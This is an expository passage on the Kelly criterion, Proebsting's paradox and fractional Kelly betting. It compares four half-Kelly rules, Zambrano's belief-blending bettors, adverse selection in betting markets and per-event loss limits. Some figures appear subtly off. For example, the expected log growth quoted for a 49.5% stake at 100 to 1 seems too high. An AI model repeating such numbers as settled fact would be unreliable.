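Peters is right that the logarithm limits the price, but a player of Menger's game will still accept a price just below that limit. He then has a 50% chance of getting heads on the first toss and being left with almost nothing. A Kelly bettor far along the doubling string is in the same position, though he reaches it through a series of bets rather than a single purchase. Peters doubts that anyone should pay such a price. He says that the logarithmic rule assumes a gamble the player can repeat many times, and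 that mathematics offers little help with a once-in-a-lifetime offer. Thorp made much the same point to Proebsting about independent bets.

Any ceiling on utility makes the expected utility of St. Petersburg games finite, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow thought a rational person's utility should have one. But a ceiling alone isn't enough to protect a bettor from a string bet. A bettor whose utility stops rising at 1,000 times his wealth would value every St. Petersburg game at a finite amount, but he could still stake 99.9% of his money on one event.

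### Double or nothing

A bettor who cares only about his expected wealth makes a different mistake. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* discusses a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a repeated gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. When Cowen asked whether this would end in "nonexistence", Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

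Such a bettor stakes all his money on each round. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) shows that his expected wealth after N rounds is (2p)^N times his starting wealth, where p is his chance of winning each round. All of that expected wealth comes from the case where he wins every round. If p is 51%, his expected wealth after ten rounds is 1.22 times his starting wealth, but the chance that he has any money left is about 1 in 840. A Kelly bettor would stake 2% of his wealth on each round.

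If the rounds never end, the risk-neutral bettor is certain to go broke. His expected wealth grows over any finite number of rounds because the winning streak still has some small chance of happening. Over the infinite sequence, that streak has zero probability and adds nothing to the expectation, so his expected wealth is zero. This contradicts Constantin's claim that going all in still maximises expected value because of such streaks. For the Kelly bettor in the doubling string, the possible loss grows but its probability does not.

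Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, disagreed about whether the risk-neutral bettor's ruin counts against maximising expected utility. One first argued that it does, because each step looks best but the policy as a whole loses everything. He later accepted that much of the problem comes from letting the game go on forever, since a Kelly bettor with no reason to stop would never collect his winnings either.

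Constantin's remedy is to treat sufficiently unlikely events as impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the naturalist Buffon proposed this for the St. Petersburg game in 1777, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. It would stop the risk-neutral bettor, whose expected gain soon depends on a very unlikely winning streak, and it would make the St. Petersburg game worth a modest sum. It would not help Proebsting's bettor, because he wins or loses with a probability of one half each.

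## Whether fractional Kelly or distrust of generous odds limits the stake

Many people who use the Kelly criterion stake only a fixed share of the amount it recommends, often half. Thorp wrote that this practice, called fractional Kelly, "(presumably) avoids" the near-total stake that a long string of improving odds can produce. Zambrano proves that his own version of fractional Kelly doesn't. Both can be right, because the usual definition of fractional Kelly covers a single bet and leaves open how to size a second bet on the same event. When the odds on a 50/50 event keep doubling, a half Kelly bettor may end up staking about 41% of his money, 50% or nearly all of it, depending on how he sizes the later bets.

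### Four versions of half Kelly

The simplest version is to stake half of what a full Kelly bettor would stake at each offer. After n offers, the full Kelly bettor has staked 1 − (3/4)^n of his bankroll, so this bettor has staked half of that, which tends to 50%. He could get the same result by locking away half of his bankroll and betting full Kelly with the rest, which is how *Who has the best probabilities?* describes fractional Kelly. Noon suspects, without offering evidence, that most people do this unknowingly because they don't count their houses and pensions as part of their bankroll.

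Another bettor might work out how much the Kelly criterion would have him add to his current position, and add half of that. Let L be his wealth if the event goes against him and W his wealth if it happens. At odds of b to 1, the full addition is ½(L − W/b), so he adds ¼(L − W/b). His first stake is ¼(1 − ½), or 12.5%. He then has L = 0.875 and W = 1.25, and his second stake is ¼(0.875 − 1.25/4), or 14.1%. The next three are 12.7%, 10.8% and 8.9%. In the long run he stakes about 18% of his remaining cash at each offer, so his total tends to 100%. This rule doesn't hold him to half the Kelly stake even when the odds don't change. If someone kept offering him 5 to 1, he would stake 20%, then 10%, then 5%, approaching the full Kelly stake of 40%.

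Zambrano treats fractional Kelly as a matter of belief. Odds of b to 1 are fair if the event has a probability of 1/(1 + b), which is the probability implied by the odds. His bettor starts with his own estimate q, blends it with the implied probability to get

p = cq + (1 − c)/(1 + b),

and bets full Kelly on p. The Kelly stake for a single bet is [p(1 + b) − 1]/b. Substituting the blend for p turns this into c[q(1 + b) − 1]/b, which is exactly c times the stake for the original estimate.

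Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same equivalence for traders in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. They also point out that a fractional Kelly bettor stakes the same amount as a full Kelly bettor who has a share c of his wealth. Whether he blends his beliefs or keeps a reserve makes no difference for one bet, but it does in a string of bets.

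With c = ½, Zambrano's bettor believes the event has a 5/12 chance when the odds are 2 to 1, and he stakes 12.5% of his bankroll. At 5 to 1 he believes the chance is 1/3, and he would have staked 20% if that offer had come first. After the first bet, he adds pL − (1 − p)W/b, which is 0.875/3 − (2/3)(1.25)/5, or another 12.5%, for a total of 25%. In the doubling string, his belief approaches 1/4 and he eventually stakes about an eighth of his remaining cash at each offer, so his total also tends to 100%.

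The last version replaces the logarithm with the utility −1/w, where w is final wealth. As SimonM (2021) notes in *Never go full Kelly*, utilities of this family lead to fractional Kelly when returns are lognormal, a common assumption about share prices. For −1/w the fraction is one half, though the match is only approximate with win-or-lose bets. The best stake at odds b makes the bettor's wealth after a win √b times his wealth after a loss, which gives a first stake of 12.1%. Each later stake in the doubling string is 1/√2 of the one before, so the total tends to 0.1213/(1 − 0.7071), or 41.4%, and stays short of his whole wealth because his utility has a low enough upper limit.

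| Version of half Kelly | Total after 1 offer | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit | 5 to 1 after 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half the full Kelly bettor's stakes | 12.5% | 28.9% | 38.1% | 47.2% | 50% | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| Half the addition from his own position | 12.5% | 39.3% | 59.0% | 84.8% | 100% | 28.1% | 20.0% |
| Full Kelly on a blended belief | 12.5% | 32.0% | 47.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
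| Utility −1/w | 12.1% | 26.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% | 41.4% | 22.1% | 17.1% |

The last two columns show that Proebsting's original effect survives in every version.

Keeping half the bankroll in reserve also increases expected growth if the odds keep rising. After ten doubling offers, the half Kelly bettor has expected log growth of 1.37, against 0.59 for the full Kelly bettor. He is slightly ahead by the second offer because he put less money into the early bets at poor odds. When each bet is settled before the next, half Kelly reduces growth, but by less than half. In Noon's example of repeated bets at 2.5 to 1 with a one in three chance of winning, a half Kelly bankroll grows about three quarters as fast as a full Kelly one.

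### Why blending with the odds doesn't limit the stake

Zambrano's fractional Kelly bettor becomes more pessimistic as the odds improve, but with c = ½ his estimate of the event's probability can never fall below half of its original value. At 1,024 to 1, the implied probability is about 0.1%, and he still gives the event a 25% chance.

This is a strong assumption. By Bayes' rule, an offer lowers a bettor's probability for the event from 50% to 25% only if the offer is three times as likely when the event won't happen as when it will. Zambrano's bettor therefore acts as if no offer, however generous, could be stronger evidence against the event than that.

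Beygelzimer and colleagues give a Bayesian justification for the blend that helps explain the floor. If a bettor has formed his estimate from t independent trials and thinks the market has seen t′ others, he should give his own estimate a weight of t/(t + t′). Betting half Kelly therefore means assuming that the market has as much evidence as he does, however far the odds move. That is reasonable when the odds stay the same, but if a bookmaker has gone from offering 2 to 1 to offering 1,024 to 1 while the bettor has learned nothing, he might well suspect that she now knows much more than he does.

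Zambrano's Theorem 5 extends his skimming result from full Kelly bettors to this bettor, for the same range of stakes. He lets the best odds anywhere in the schedule determine the bettor's belief, which makes the bettor as wary as the blend allows.

However, the bookmaker has to promise the half Kelly bettor much more. To get a bettor to stake 90% of his wealth for expected log growth of 0.01, she needs to offer odds on the last part of the bet of about 102 to 1 if he bets full Kelly and about 31,200 to 1 if he bets half Kelly. The half Kelly bettor thinks he has only a one in four chance of winning, so he won't risk falling to a tenth of his wealth unless a win would multiply it by at least 1,000, compared with ten for the full Kelly bettor. A bookmaker's limited funds therefore protect the half Kelly bettor much more.

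### A bettor whose suspicion keeps growing

Zambrano then looks for a belief rule that does limit the stake. His "doubly conservative" bettor also maximises expected log growth, but the bettor's belief falls towards zero faster than 1/ln(b) as the odds improve.

The speed matters because of what the bettor requires before he accepts a schedule. If he stops adding to his bet at odds b with belief p, his wealth after a win is bp/(1 − p) times his wealth after a loss, L. Taking expected logarithms, with starting wealth set at 1, he is at least as well off as if he hadn't bet when

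ln L + p ln[bp/(1 − p)] ≥ 0.

If p never falls below ¼, the second term grows without limit as the odds rise, and it can make up for any L above zero. If p falls faster than 1/ln(b), then p ln(b) tends to zero and the second term has a maximum, which sets a minimum for L. Even if p tends to zero, the second term can still grow without limit, for example when p falls like 1/√ln(b).

By Theorem 6, each doubly conservative bettor who starts from 50% has a limit, below 100% of his wealth, that his stake never exceeds under any schedule.

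In Zambrano's example, the bettor blends the logarithms of the two probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. With an original estimate of ½ and c = ½, his belief is

p = 1/√(2(1 + b)).

This is 41% at 2 to 1, 7% at 100 to 1 and about 2% at 1,000 to 1. The most he will stake under any schedule is about 19.2% of his wealth. A bookmaker could reach that figure by charging him 6.2% of his wealth for the right to bet at about 8.6 to 1, at which he would stake another 13.0%. Better odds would make him too suspicious to pay as much.

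Zambrano's introduction claims a limit for "any sequence of bets", but the 19% figure holds only for a schedule that the bettor sees at the outset. If the doubling odds arrive unannounced, the same bettor has 11.2% at stake after the first offer, 18.4% after the second and 23.2% after the third, and the total tends to about 35%. If the odds rose continuously from evens, it would tend to about 42%. The total passes 19% because he makes his early bets while he is still fairly optimistic and can't undo them at the old odds once he becomes suspicious. He also judges each new offer against the position he already has instead of against not betting.

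So this bettor's stake still has a limit, but it is about twice as high as the theorem suggests. Other beliefs that only just meet Zambrano's condition would give no limit in an unannounced string of offers, because the bettor's stake then depends on the sum of his beliefs over all the offers, and that sum can grow without bound.

Zambrano offers his second belief rule to show what a rule would need to do to escape the paradox, but he doesn't defend either rule as correct. He calls the escape a "half open door" because the bettor can still be exploited up to his limit.

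### What a generous offer reveals

Whether a bettor should be this suspicious depends on why he was offered the odds. At 100 to 1, the logarithmic blend lowers his probability for the event from 50% to 7%, which is justified if he is about 13 times as likely to get the offer when the event is going to fail as when it is going to happen. That could easily be true if the bookmaker has inside information, but not if she misprinted her price list.

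*Never Go Full Kelly* gives a rough scale for bets where the other side may know something. Full Kelly is right for someone who knows everything the market knows and more, half Kelly for someone who knows as much as the market but different things, and zero for someone who knows nothing the market doesn't. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on combining an election model that gave a candidate a 90% chance with a betting market that gave 62%. He would settle on about 80%, which puts roughly two thirds of the weight on the model.

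Other people's estimates are worth taking seriously. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in an online contest called ProbabilitySports, a plain average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. In theory, perfectly rational traders who knew each other to be rational would defer to the market entirely and never bet on their disagreements. *I refuse to join any club that would have me*, an essay on adverse selection, argues more generally that someone's willingness to trade with you is a reason to think the trade is worse than it looked, though it may still be worth making.

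Noon gives an example from football. In the week before Manchester United played Chelsea in April 2010, the odds on United suddenly lengthened after their star striker, Wayne Rooney, limped off in another match. A bettor with a fixed estimate would have seen a better price and bet more. Rooney missed the Chelsea game, and United lost. The odds were still an imperfect guide to the news, since they moved back in United's favour when the club confirmed that Rooney would be out.

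Distrusting generous odds lowers expected growth when the odds carry no information. If the event has a 50% chance, a full Kelly bettor who gets a single offer of 100 to 1 stakes 49.5% of his wealth, for expected log growth of 1.62. The doubly conservative bettor in Zambrano's example stakes 6.1%, for expected log growth of 0.95. At 1,000 to 1 he stakes only about 2%. He always stakes something on a bet that looked favourable to begin with, but when the odds are already very generous, he stakes less as they improve.

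The logarithmic blend can also sacrifice much of the growth when the odds are modest. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* gives the example of a rich eccentric who offers even money on a game that the bettor loses only if two fair coins both land heads. The bettor can see that the game is honest, so he has a 75% chance of winning, and the Kelly stake is half his wealth. The blend would lower his estimated chance of winning to 61% and his stake to 22.5% of his wealth, reducing his growth rate by about a third. The post recommends betting boldly where nobody competent is on the other side, and being wary in busy markets where most people have no real advantage.

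A puzzle in the comments on *Kelly Bet or Update?* shows that even a suspicious offer need not lower the player's estimate of an event's probability. A pot of gold lies behind one of a million doors. The host takes the right door and two random others, picks one of the three at random, and offers an even-money bet that the gold is behind it. The player should refuse, since he would lose two times in three, but his estimate for that door should still rise from one in a million to one in three. Another commenter adds that if the host doesn't use what he knows to set the terms, they contain no information, so the player has no reason to adjust for them.

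Evidence from real markets also suggests that one level of distrust won't suit every bet. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. It found that informed traders moved prices more in markets about a single name than in broad ones. It also found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no", so someone betting "no" in those markets gets good odds because of other people's mistakes.

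Uncertainty about one's own estimate is a separate reason to bet less. SimonM suggests staking a share 1 − 1/(1 + S²) of the Kelly amount, where S is the bettor's edge divided by its standard deviation. Better odds raise the bettor's apparent edge, so this rule can move him closer to full Kelly as the odds in a string improve, even though he then has more reason to wonder what the bookmaker knows.

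A bettor also has to avoid making the same correction twice. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that betting a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on an estimate that Bayes' rule has already pulled back. If he has lowered his probability because of the odds, he needs another reason to halve the stake as well, such as a dislike of large swings. *Kelly Bet or Update?* suggests that people who bet a quarter of Kelly should ask whether they put only 25% credence on their own view or are just afraid of losing.

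### A limit on the loss from one event

A bettor who can't tell what the odds reveal could limit how much he is willing to lose on one event. For a 50/50 event, a single Kelly bet is always less than 50% of his wealth, so a limit of 50% would never affect it, but it could restrict a series of bets made as the odds improve. If he were offered 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, he would stake 25%, 18.75% and then the 6.25% left under the limit.

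However, he uses up his limit on the worst odds, so his expected log growth stays at 0.16 whatever offers come later. The bettor who stakes half the full Kelly amount each time can't lose more than 50% either, but he still has money for the tenth offer, when his expected log growth reaches 1.37. A fixed limit therefore works better with smaller early stakes.

Under the Kelly criterion the bettor would keep adding to his stake, so he has reason to stop at the limit only if he doubts his 50% estimate or believes that losing more than half his money would be worse than the logarithm implies. The limit also has to apply to the combined stake on all bets that would lose for the same reason. For example, a person on a betting exchange can back a team to win and also back several exact scores in the same match, and an early goal for the other side could hurt all of those bets at once.

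The limit has to include the full amount the bettor paid for his bets, even after they have lost most of their value. Suppose a trader may hold no more than $1 million of any one share at current prices. He buys $1 million worth, and the price halves. His holding is now worth $500,000, so the rule allows him to buy another $500,000 worth. If he does this after each of ten halvings, he will have spent $6 million, and he will lose all of it if the company fails.

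The same kind of rule would not help a Kelly bettor in the doubling string. His bets, valued at current odds, are never worth more than 34% of his original bankroll, even as his total stake approaches all of it.
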